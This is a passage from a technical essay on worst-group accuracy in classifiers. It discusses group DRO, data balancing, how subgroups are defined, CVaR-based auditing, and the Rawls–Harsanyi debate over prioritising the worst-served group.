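Among 10,000 people at the original shares, A makes 380 errors in the large group and 200 in the small one, while B makes 760 and 75. Switching from A to B therefore prevents 125 errors in the small group but adds 380 in the large one. A developer who counts all errors equally should choose A if they expect the shares to stay the same, and B if they expect the small group to grow past 13.8%. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) motivates worst-group accuracy in this way, noting that errors on rare groups do more damage when those groups become more common after deployment. Someone might also prefer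 B at a share of 5% because the small group fares so badly under A, but that is an ethical argument that the arithmetic does not settle.

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure performance in the other groups. If B's accuracy in the large group fell from 92% to 86%, its worst-group accuracy would still be 85%.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the worst group is often small. Suppose a model is 85% accurate in each of ten groups and the test set has 50 examples of each. Chance moves each group's score up or down by about 5 points, and the lowest of the ten will on average be around 77%. The model then appears to do badly on one group even though it is equally accurate in all ten. To get more reliable figures, Sagawa and colleagues re-split the text dataset they used, putting 30% of it in the test set, compared with about 5% in the standard version.

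### How group DRO works

Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Group DRO, or group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the highest loss among the groups. It needs to know the group of every training example, but the finished model does not receive this information. The algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats these steps, as Sagawa and colleagues describe them:

1. Pick a group g at random, and then a training example from it.
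2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q·ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on the example. The size of the step is proportional to q_g.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η_q is 0.1. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would be 0.73 after ten draws from each group and 0.88 after twenty. Examples from that group would then change the model about seven times as much as examples from the other. In real training, the larger steps reduce the second group's loss, so its weight grows more slowly and another group may overtake it.

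For convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. The algorithm optimizes loss instead of accuracy because accuracy changes in jumps and gives no direction for adjusting the parameters, but the model with the lowest worst-group loss may not have the highest worst-group accuracy.

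Sagawa and colleagues show that, with convex losses, training with some fixed set of group weights leads to the same model as group DRO. Training for the worst case is then the same as training for one particular target distribution. This equivalence can fail for non-convex losses. In an example they construct, the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

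### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

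In the Waterbirds test data, half of the birds of each type appear on each background, which gives enough examples to measure accuracy in the rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, however, they weight the groups by their shares in the training data. With this weighting, a classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Its average accuracy on the unweighted test images would be 50%.

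CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities, and the model has to decide whether a person's hair is blond. About 24% of the women in the training data are blond, but only 2% of the men. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.

The table shows test accuracy on both datasets for networks trained in three ways.

| Dataset and training | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
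|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

Average accuracy never falls below 91%, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 6.7% to 88.3%. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with early stopping comes close to the hypothetical background classifier, but this is hard to see from its average accuracy of 93.8%.

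### Why regularisation mattered

With standard settings, group DRO did nothing for the worst group on CelebA. The networks were large enough to memorise the training data, and both methods reached at least 99.9% training accuracy in every group. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, there is no worst group left for group DRO to work on. The failure appears only on new images, where the network does much worse on blond men than on the other groups. (Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO as no better than ordinary training under these conditions, but on Waterbirds it scored 76.9% to ERM's 60.0%.)

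Regularisation techniques keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried two. The first was an ℓ₂ penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameter values θ. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, which in these experiments meant a single pass through the training images.

A regularised network cannot fit every example, so the training method determines which ones it gets wrong. On CelebA with the strong penalty, ordinary training reached only 40.4% accuracy on the rare group, even on the training data. Group DRO reached 93.4% training accuracy in its worst group, and it kept most of that accuracy on new images because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test results.

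Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its number of training examples and C is a tunable constant. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C was too large, the small groups did better but the larger ones did worse.

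### Balancing the data

Making the groups equal in size before or during training takes less compute. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares group DRO with two ways of doing this. Subsampling discards examples at random until every group is the same size as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and about 3% of those in CelebA. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from each group equally often.

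The next table compares their worst-group results with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who had also tried reweighting. MultiNLI is a text dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions, so non-contradictory pairs that contain them are rare.

| Experiment and method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
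|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues: ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Sagawa and colleagues: reweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Sagawa and colleagues: group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues: ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Idrissi and colleagues: reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Idrissi and colleagues: subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues: group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

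The two experiments differ most on ordinary training (ERM), which scores about 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA in the later one. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, trying 50 random combinations of settings for each method and keeping the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Against this better-tuned ERM, group DRO leads by 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. Much of group DRO's original advantage on these datasets seems to have come from comparison with a weakly tuned baseline, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found with other methods on DomainBed.

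MultiNLI was the only dataset on which group DRO was clearly better than balancing. On CivilComments, the dataset of online comments where group DRO had stood out in WILDS, simple reweighting scored 72.0% and group DRO 69.9%. Subsampling took about 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO.

Throwing away most of the data can improve worst-group accuracy when it leaves the groups equal in size. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label for 95% of the training images, and a large network can memorise the exceptions. Once all four groups are the same size, the background no longer predicts the label, so relying on it brings no benefit. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a version of this for a simple linear classifier, under assumptions that include heavy-tailed data, meaning data with relatively frequent extreme values.

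Group labels mattered more for choosing between trained models than for training them. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. A developer who trains for the worst group but picks the final model by average accuracy is therefore still partly optimizing for the average.

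Later research traces much of the problem to a network's last layer, which uses the features computed by earlier layers to assign a label. Retraining only that layer on held-out data often raises worst-group accuracy. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining helped when the held-out data were better balanced between the groups than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. The experiments did not support the researchers' initial hypothesis that the gains were related to how the training examples' features cluster around their class averages.

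Wang and colleagues add that a network with poor worst-group accuracy may still contain good features. Their method, ProME, therefore retrains the last layer of each candidate network on balanced data before choosing between them. They report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. However, their main comparison takes the earlier methods' results from the original papers, and ERM's changing scores show how much such results depend on the settings.

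### Which shifts the methods help with

Most of this evidence comes from a few datasets with one conspicuous misleading cue. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They describe an input x by its core features, such as the shape of a bird, and an attribute a, such as the background. By Bayes' rule,

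P(y given x) = [P(core given y) / P(core)] · [P(a given y, core) / P(a given core)] · P(y)

Yang and colleagues assume that the first factor stays the same between training and use. A spurious correlation, or a shortage of examples with a certain attribute, distorts the second factor, and a shortage of examples with a certain label distorts the third. Yang and colleagues also consider the case in which an attribute never appears in the training data.

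They then separated the part of the network that computes features from the final classifier and balanced the training data for one part at a time. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed compared with ordinary training.

| Kind of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
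| Rare label | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Existing methods showed a similar pattern in the main comparison, where developers had no attribute labels and methods such as group DRO had to treat each class label as a group. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset with rare labels and attributes, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.7%. On MIMIC-CXR, another X-ray dataset where the main problem is rare attributes, it scored 67.4%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary training.

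Yang and colleagues conclude that research has made no progress on attributes absent from the training data. Their results include an exception, in which one method scored 33.1% on a dataset of animal photographs and ordinary training scored 27.7%, but gains this large were rare. A developer whose patients include a group absent from the training data therefore has little reason to expect these methods to help.

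Choosing models by their accuracy on the label they predict worst can partly make up for missing group labels, because it requires no group information. When Yang and colleagues tried this on six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower than with the best possible choice. When they chose by overall accuracy, it was 15.0 points lower on average, and 30.9 points lower on CheXpert.

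### Accuracy and precision

In a medical test, precision is the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the worst group.

The two models from the earlier example show how worst-group accuracy can rise while precision falls. Suppose the small group is the 5% of patients who have the disease and the large group is those who do not. Among 10,000 patients, model A correctly flags 300 of the 500 sick ones and wrongly flags 380 healthy ones, so its precision is 300/680, or 44%. Model B correctly flags 425 sick patients and wrongly flags 760 healthy ones, so its precision is 36%. Model B has the higher worst-group accuracy, 85% compared with 60%, despite its lower precision, because precision depends on how common the disease is and worst-group accuracy does not.

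Yang and colleagues observed this trade-off as a correlation among existing models, though they call it fundamental. A third model with accuracies of 96% and 85% would have a precision of 53% and beat model A on both measures. The trade-off arises when a model gains accuracy on sick patients only by classifying more people as sick.

Developers can produce such a change without retraining the model, by lowering the score threshold for a positive answer. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measured this effect for groups that combine several demographic attributes. One method that adjusts a model's decisions after training lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points on average. The loss was only 3.2 points when measured by balanced accuracy, the mean of a group's accuracy on positive and on negative cases. Most of the apparent harm therefore came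 from the method's choice of threshold. An auditor who sees only worst-group accuracy can mistake a change of threshold for a large loss in the model's ability to tell cases apart.

### Does the average have to fall?

If a model already has the highest average accuracy that any available model can reach, improving its worst group will usually lower its accuracy on other groups. Trained models are seldom at that limit, because developers have finite data and imperfect settings, so average and worst-group accuracy can rise together. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO was more accurate than ordinary training both on average (96.6% versus 95.7%) and in the worst group (84.6% versus 21.3%).

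That comparison favors group DRO, though, because ordinary training with standard settings averaged 97.3%. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, group DRO's average was 3.5 points lower on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI, but its worst-group accuracy was 11 to 41 points higher. Rare groups have little effect on the average. If blond men are as rare in the CelebA test set as in training, a gain of 41 points for them raises the average by only about 0.35 points, so even a small loss among everyone else outweighs that increase.

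Economists and statisticians describe the limit as a frontier, the set of models that cannot be improved on one goal without giving up some of another. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, point out that finding it requires full knowledge of the data distribution. With limited data, a designer can only approximate a point on the frontier, and the resulting losses fall unequally on the groups. The designer therefore also has to decide how many examples to collect from each group.

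A model that is not on the frontier can be improved for both groups. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical test of whether an algorithm is on the frontier when records of outcomes are incomplete. If an algorithm fails the test, there is another that has lower error in both groups and treats them at least as equally, without using group membership as an input. The proof also shows how to find the algorithm with the largest guaranteed improvement for both groups.

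Better features are one way to approach the frontier. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on images rose consistently when networks started from larger and more varied pretraining datasets. The mix of training data also matters. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) adjusted the mix to raise worst-group accuracy. That accuracy was slightly higher than when the mix was adjusted for the paper's usual objective, and average accuracy was similar.

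Some fairness requirements force even the best possible model to make errors. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) discusses one of them, demographic parity, which requires positive answers to be equally common in each group. If 10% of one group and 40% of another have a disease, any common rate of positive answers must differ from the true rate in at least one group, and the two groups' error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points. Improving worst-group accuracy doesn't force errors in this way, because a model that makes no errors also has perfect worst-group accuracy. Any resulting loss in average accuracy therefore comes from the limits of the data and the models.

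Whether a paper reports gains in both worst-group and average accuracy can also depend on how the average was calculated. Konti and colleagues predicted whether people in the Adult dataset earned more than $50,000, and divided them into six groups by race and income. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 8% to 56% and average accuracy from 54.7% to 69.5%. But this average gives each group equal weight, although white people with incomes up to $50,000 make up 64% of the dataset and two of the other groups only about 1% each. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would score 50% by this method and 76% if every person counted once. The reported rise therefore doesn't show whether group DRO made more or fewer errors across the whole population. Konti and colleagues say that its gains for the worst group typically come with lower mean accuracy.

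## Who decides what the groups are?

Konti and colleagues divided the people in the Adult dataset into six groups by race and income. If they had used age or sex instead, the same predictions would have given a different worst-group accuracy. Alloula, Jones and colleagues write in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) that researchers choose groups partly because certain attributes are already recorded, and partly because they want a model to be fair to particular people. Neither reason ensures that the groups match where a model fails. Alloula and colleagues cite research in which the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four commonly used ethnic groups than between them.

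### Groups that hide other groups

Suppose a hospital tests a pneumonia classifier on equal numbers of younger women, younger men, older women and older men, with these accuracies:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| Older | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| All ages | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Worst-group accuracy is 85% if the hospital groups patients by sex, 85% if it groups them by age, and 75% if it groups them by both. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party.

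Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. For each yes-or-no attribute, a group's definition can require a yes, require a no or ignore the attribute, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. Kearns and colleagues studied how hard it is to find a badly treated group among so many, measuring fairness by how often each group receives a positive decision. If a group receives positive decisions far more often than other people, membership in it helps predict the decisions. They prove that finding such a group is as hard as finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions slightly better than chance, a problem known as weak agnostic learning.

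No known method solves this problem efficiently in every case, but ordinary machine-learning techniques often work in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes how Kearns and colleagues turned the search into a training method. An "auditor" repeatedly looks for the group with the largest violation, and a "learner" adjusts the classifier in response. The auditor can only find groups that the recorded attributes describe. The survey also cites later experiments in which common fairness methods often met their requirement for each attribute separately but violated it for combinations of attributes.

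### Why the lowest score falls as groups multiply

Dividing the data into more groups can expose a real failure, but it also lowers measured worst-group accuracy by chance. The table shows this effect for different numbers of groups in the earlier example, where the model is 85% accurate in every group and there are 50 test examples per group.

| Number of groups | Average of the lowest score | Chance that some group scores 76% or less |
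|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 6% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 23% |
| 10 | 76.9% | 48% |
| 40 | 73.3% | 93% |
| 100 | 71.3% | 99.8% |

An auditor who tests 40 groups and finds one at 73% therefore has little evidence that the model treats that group worse. Retesting the group on new examples or using a larger test set would help. With 500 examples per group, the lowest of ten scores would average about 82.5%.

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of photographs redrawn in different visual styles. With K types of object and K styles, there are K² groups. On the harder datasets, worst-group accuracy approached zero as K grew, although average accuracy stayed relatively high. Developers could hardly use worst-group accuracy to choose training settings, because many settings scored zero and the differences between the others were mostly noise.

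Mussard and colleagues propose choosing settings by the average accuracy of the M worst groups. They tested M = 3 on images of textures, using subsampling. When K was 4 or more, this rule gave higher worst-group accuracy on the test data than choosing by the single worst group. At K = 8, even choosing by ordinary accuracy worked slightly better than choosing by the single worst group.

The rule reduces the noise but does not remove it. In the example with ten equally served groups, the three lowest scores would still average just under 80%. The rule can also hide a failure when used to report results, because groups at 50%, 95% and 95% have the same average as three groups at 80%. Mussard and colleagues use it only to choose the settings, and still judge the final model by its score on the worst group.

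### Training on the wrong groups

Methods such as group DRO also need groups during training, which can differ from the groups used to evaluate the model. Alloula and colleagues kept the test groups fixed and varied only the training groups. They based their experiment on a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex, a gap that rebalancing the training data by sex had not closed. Researchers later found that men's and women's images differed in how often they showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model was using to predict disease. When they balanced the test data for these objects, the model did equally well for both sexes.

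Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lungs. In the training data, pacemakers were associated with the disease, and this pattern held for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, pacemakers and disease were unrelated. They also built datasets of digits, celebrity photographs and online comments with the same proportions, replacing pacemakers and sex with other attributes. They then trained 306 models, using ordinary training and four methods meant to reduce bias, with up to 15 ways of grouping the data.

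The table describes the groupings by the X-ray attributes, but its results also cover other datasets. It gives averages for group DRO and for resampling, which draws training examples from each group equally often.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and disease | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
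| Pacemaker and disease | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker and disease, with noise in 50% of the group labels | 74.1% | 5.6 points |
| Pacemaker, sex and disease | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping the training data by pacemaker and disease helped the worse-served sex much more than grouping it by sex did. Grouping by sex differed from using no groups by only about one point, which is within the variation between training runs. AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, gives stronger evidence of harm. Grouping by sex or its counterpart lowered AUC in 10 of 16 experiments. With group DRO and resampling, the best groupings raised AUC by more than 0.10 and the worst lowered it by up to 0.04.

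The proportions in the training data explain much of this. Each sex supplies half of the images, so giving the sexes equal weight changes nothing, and pacemaker and disease are still both present or both absent in 87.5% of images. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and disease removes the overall association. But most of the images with only one of the two come from one sex, so after weighting, pacemaker and disease agree in 36% of that sex's images and 73% of the other's. Giving equal weight to all eight combinations of pacemaker, sex and disease also removes the association within each sex.

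Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data, and found correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 between this closeness and the models' performance. But nearly all the groupings fall into two clusters on this measure, so the correlations mainly show that models perform better with groupings that break the association than with those that leave it intact.

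Imperfect labels harmed performance less than irrelevant groups did. Performance declined once more than 10% of the pacemaker-and-disease labels were noisy, but group DRO and resampling still did better than ordinary training. Splitting useful groups into smaller ones made little difference. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) instead handles uncertain labels by giving each example a probability of belonging to each group.

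Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to train on those groups. Their evidence comes only from misleading correlations that they built in themselves, so they knew the cause. A gap with another cause, such as too few examples from one group, may call for a different grouping. They still recommend measuring results for the groups that people care about. For example, a hospital could train on groups defined by pacemaker and disease, and report accuracy by sex.

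### Worst cases without named groups

Developers who lack group labels, or do not trust them, can try to protect every group above a certain size. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe a measure from finance that does this, conditional value at risk (CVaR). It gives the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data:

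CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and η is a threshold. The best η is the loss that only a share α of the examples exceed, so CVaR is the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest losses. No group of at least that size can have a higher average loss, even if nobody has thought to define that group.

This guarantee can be very pessimistic. The pneumonia classifier mislabels 8% of the X-rays at hospital A. The worst 20% of the images includes all of these errors, so the error rate in that group is 8/20, or 40%. For the worst 5%, it is 100%. With the 0/1 loss, CVaR is the overall error rate divided by α, capped at 100%, so ranking models by CVaR adds nothing to ranking them by average accuracy. A loss that also reflects the model's confidence avoids this problem, but the worst 20% may still be unrelated hard cases.

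Divergence-based DRO, which Duchi and Namkoong study more generally, takes the worst case over all distributions Q within a set distance of the training distribution P:

R(θ) = max E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)], over all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ

θ stands for the model's parameters, X for a data example and D_f for a measure of how far Q reweights the data. The radius ρ limits this reweighting. The guarantee covers every distribution inside the radius, including many that correspond to no recognisable group. In Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, the method improved results on rare and difficult cases, at some cost to the average.

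Duchi and Namkoong give no general rule for choosing D_f and ρ. One option they suggest is to sort the training data by outcome, divide it into five groups, and choose the settings that give the lowest loss on the worst group. So a method that trains without groups may still need them for tuning.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to services that retrain on their users' data. If a speech recogniser works badly for people with a minority accent, some of them stop using it, and the next version learns from fewer of them. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers of users and similar accuracy. Small chance differences grew, and after 500 rounds of ordinary training one group contributed almost no data.

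To prevent this, Hashimoto and colleagues measure distance with the chi-square divergence. They prove that the expected loss of a group with share α is at most the worst-case loss over all distributions within a radius of (1/α − 1)² around the overall population. A developer therefore needs to know only a lower limit on the smallest group's share.

For a group that makes up 20% of the data (α = 0.2), the radius is 16. Suppose again that a classifier mislabels 8% of the images. A distribution containing only those images has a divergence of 1/0.08 − 1 = 11.5, which is within the radius, so the bound on the group's error rate is 100%. But the group's error rate cannot exceed 40%, even if the group contains every mislabeled image. A radius of 1/α − 1 = 4 would be large enough to include every group of this size, and the bound would still be 62%. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the bound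 is tighter when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

A loose bound can still be useful for training. When Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete task with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, users in the minority group were more satisfied than with ordinary training.

### Auditing by attributes and minimum size

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024), Li, Namkoong and Xia use the worst subpopulation to test finished models. An auditor chooses attributes Z, such as age and race, and a minimum share α. The auditor uses part of the data to estimate the model's expected loss for each value of Z, and the rest to calculate the average loss over the share α with the highest estimated losses, correcting for errors in the first estimate. The auditor does not have to list combinations of attributes or divide age into bands.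 Up to estimation error, the result covers every subpopulation defined by Z with a share of at least α.

An auditor who cannot settle on α can set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest share at which the worst subpopulation stays within that limit. If that share is 3%, all larger subpopulations stay within the limit too. If it is 60%, the model may fail for a majority of people.

Li and colleagues audited four models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, using data on 4,788 patients. Grouping patients by both age and race revealed differences that grouping by either alone did not. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, even for the worst 5% of patients. All four models did badly on those patients, with losses up to six times their average. Li and colleagues chose 5% based on the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

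They also compared models on FMoW, the satellite dataset from WILDS. The audit used images up to 2013, and the table compares that setting with results on images from 2016 to 2018.

| Model | Accuracy on older images | Average loss on older images | Later accuracy | Later accuracy in Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
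| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

DenseNet with IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images. The audit instead ranked CLIP WiSE-FT highest, which did best on the later images. This is a single correct choice from four models, so it does not establish how often the audit would choose correctly. CLIP was also pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs, far more data than the other models.

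The auditor's choice of Z can change the result considerably. When Li and colleagues added the correct land-use category to Z, the worst-case loss rose sharply for all four models. If Z includes every input and the label, the worst subpopulation can again be a collection of unrelated mistakes. An audit with only region in Z cannot detect a failure that affects one type of building. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can be too conservative when some values of Z are naturally close together, such as neighbouring ages.

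### Mislabelled examples

Training for the worst cases, as distributionally robust optimization (DRO) does, also gives more weight to examples with wrong labels, because a good model has a high loss on them. *DORO* (2021) reports that the accuracy of DRO models on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, jumped up and down during training. Removing the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ordinary model made DRO stable and improved its results. Adding new outliers to the cleaned data made DRO worse again.

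This remedy could also remove the people DRO is supposed to protect, because a high loss does not show whether an example is mislabelled or belongs to a neglected group. Waterbirds on land, for instance, are rare and hard for an ordinary model, so the remedy would probably discard some of them.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tries to separate minority groups from mislabelled examples by giving extra weight only to groups that a simple rule can identify. Such a rule can pick out birds on an unusual background, but not randomly mislabelled birds. With noisy labels on Waterbirds and CelebA, this approach had much higher worst-group accuracy than a method that gives extra weight to every misclassified example. It assumes that the groups in need of protection are simple to describe and that labelling errors are not. If one clinic systematically mislabels its images, a simple rule could pick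 out those errors too.

### Shifts inside a group

Even when the groups are right, a group's members may change. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested this with blond men, the smallest group in CelebA. In their modified dataset, the blond men in the training set don't wear glasses and those in the test set do. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on the original dataset and 59.8% on the modified one. Its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because the group is so small.

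Group DRO can give blond men more weight, but it cannot learn from blond men with glasses if the training images contain none. Divergence-based DRO has the same limitation because it also only reweights existing examples. Jo and colleagues therefore allow small changes to the features the network computes from each image, and train on the changes that do the most harm. They allow larger changes in smaller groups, because a few examples are a less reliable guide to the whole group.

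This raised worst-group accuracy on the changed CelebA dataset to 72.1%, still well below the method's 90.4% on the original. The two tests used different images, so some of the drop may be because the men with glasses were harder to classify. The experiment also changes abruptly from no glasses to glasses on everyone, so it does not show how much accuracy would fall with a more gradual change.

On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues trained on waterfowl and tested on seabirds within the group of waterbirds on land. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy seemed to rise, from 90.6% on the original dataset to 91.7%. This apparent rise came from an error in the original labels, which counted three landbird species as waterbirds and so put them in the wrong groups. With corrected labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 94.1% on the original dataset and fell with the shift to seabirds.

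## Should the worst-served group set the standard?

Even when everyone agrees on the groups, somebody has to decide how much the lowest score among them should count. One reason to care about it is that the mix of users may change after deployment. The ethical argument applies even if the mix never changes. It has three premises:

1. Correct answers help people and errors harm them, so whoever chooses a model distributes benefits and harms.
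2. Benefits and harms should be distributed so that the worst-off people do as well as possible.
3. The worst-off people are the members of the group for which the model is least accurate.

If all three are true, developers should choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Philosophers and economists have mostly argued about whether the worst-off should come first. Their arguments apply to a classifier only if low accuracy also identifies the worst-off, and that assumption is easier to doubt.

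### Rawls and Harsanyi

The best-known defence of putting the worst-off first is *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the philosopher John Rawls. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) quotes his second principle of justice, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they are "reasonably expected to be to everyone's advantage" and attached to positions open to all. The first condition is the difference principle, which in Rawls's final wording requires inequalities to bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This is an application of maximin, the rule that prefers the option whose worst-off party does best.

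Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents or sex. He argues that they would make the worst position as good as possible, since they might end up in it. He finds such caution reasonable only in some decisions, when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could otherwise face an outcome they could hardly accept.

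The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend the average. Suppose a person has an equal chance of becoming any member of society. A rational person maximises expected utility (wellbeing weighted by probability), which in this case is the average utility of all members. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi objects that maximin gives absurd advice in everyday life. Someone in New York who is offered a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job, because the plane there might crash.

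The disagreement affects the choice between the earlier models A (96% accurate for 95% of people and 60% for the other 5%) and B (92% and 85% for the same two groups). Someone who did not know their own group would be more likely to get a correct answer from A, so Harsanyi's argument favours A if all errors are equally bad.

Rawls's condition that nobody can estimate the probabilities does not hold here, because the test data show the size of each group. His other two conditions depend on what the model is for. An app that names garden birds will not leave anyone with an unacceptable outcome, but a cancer test that is wrong for 40% of a group might.

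Harsanyi averages utility, though, not accuracy. Switching from A to B adds 380 errors in the large group for every 125 it prevents in the small one, so B has the higher average utility if an error in the small group does more than 3.04 (380/125) times as much harm as one in the large group. That could happen if members of the small group have less access to a second opinion. The same threshold applies if errors are equally harmful but each member of the small group is given more weight. A follower of Harsanyi also has to consider later effects, such as badly served users leaving, as they do in the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues.

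Under maximin, no such ratio is too high. A model with 86% accuracy in both groups would rank above B, although among 10,000 people it would make 570 more errors in the large group and only 5 fewer in the small one. Few people would accept 114 additional errors for each one prevented unless the ones prevented were much more serious.

### Equality, priority and a sufficient minimum

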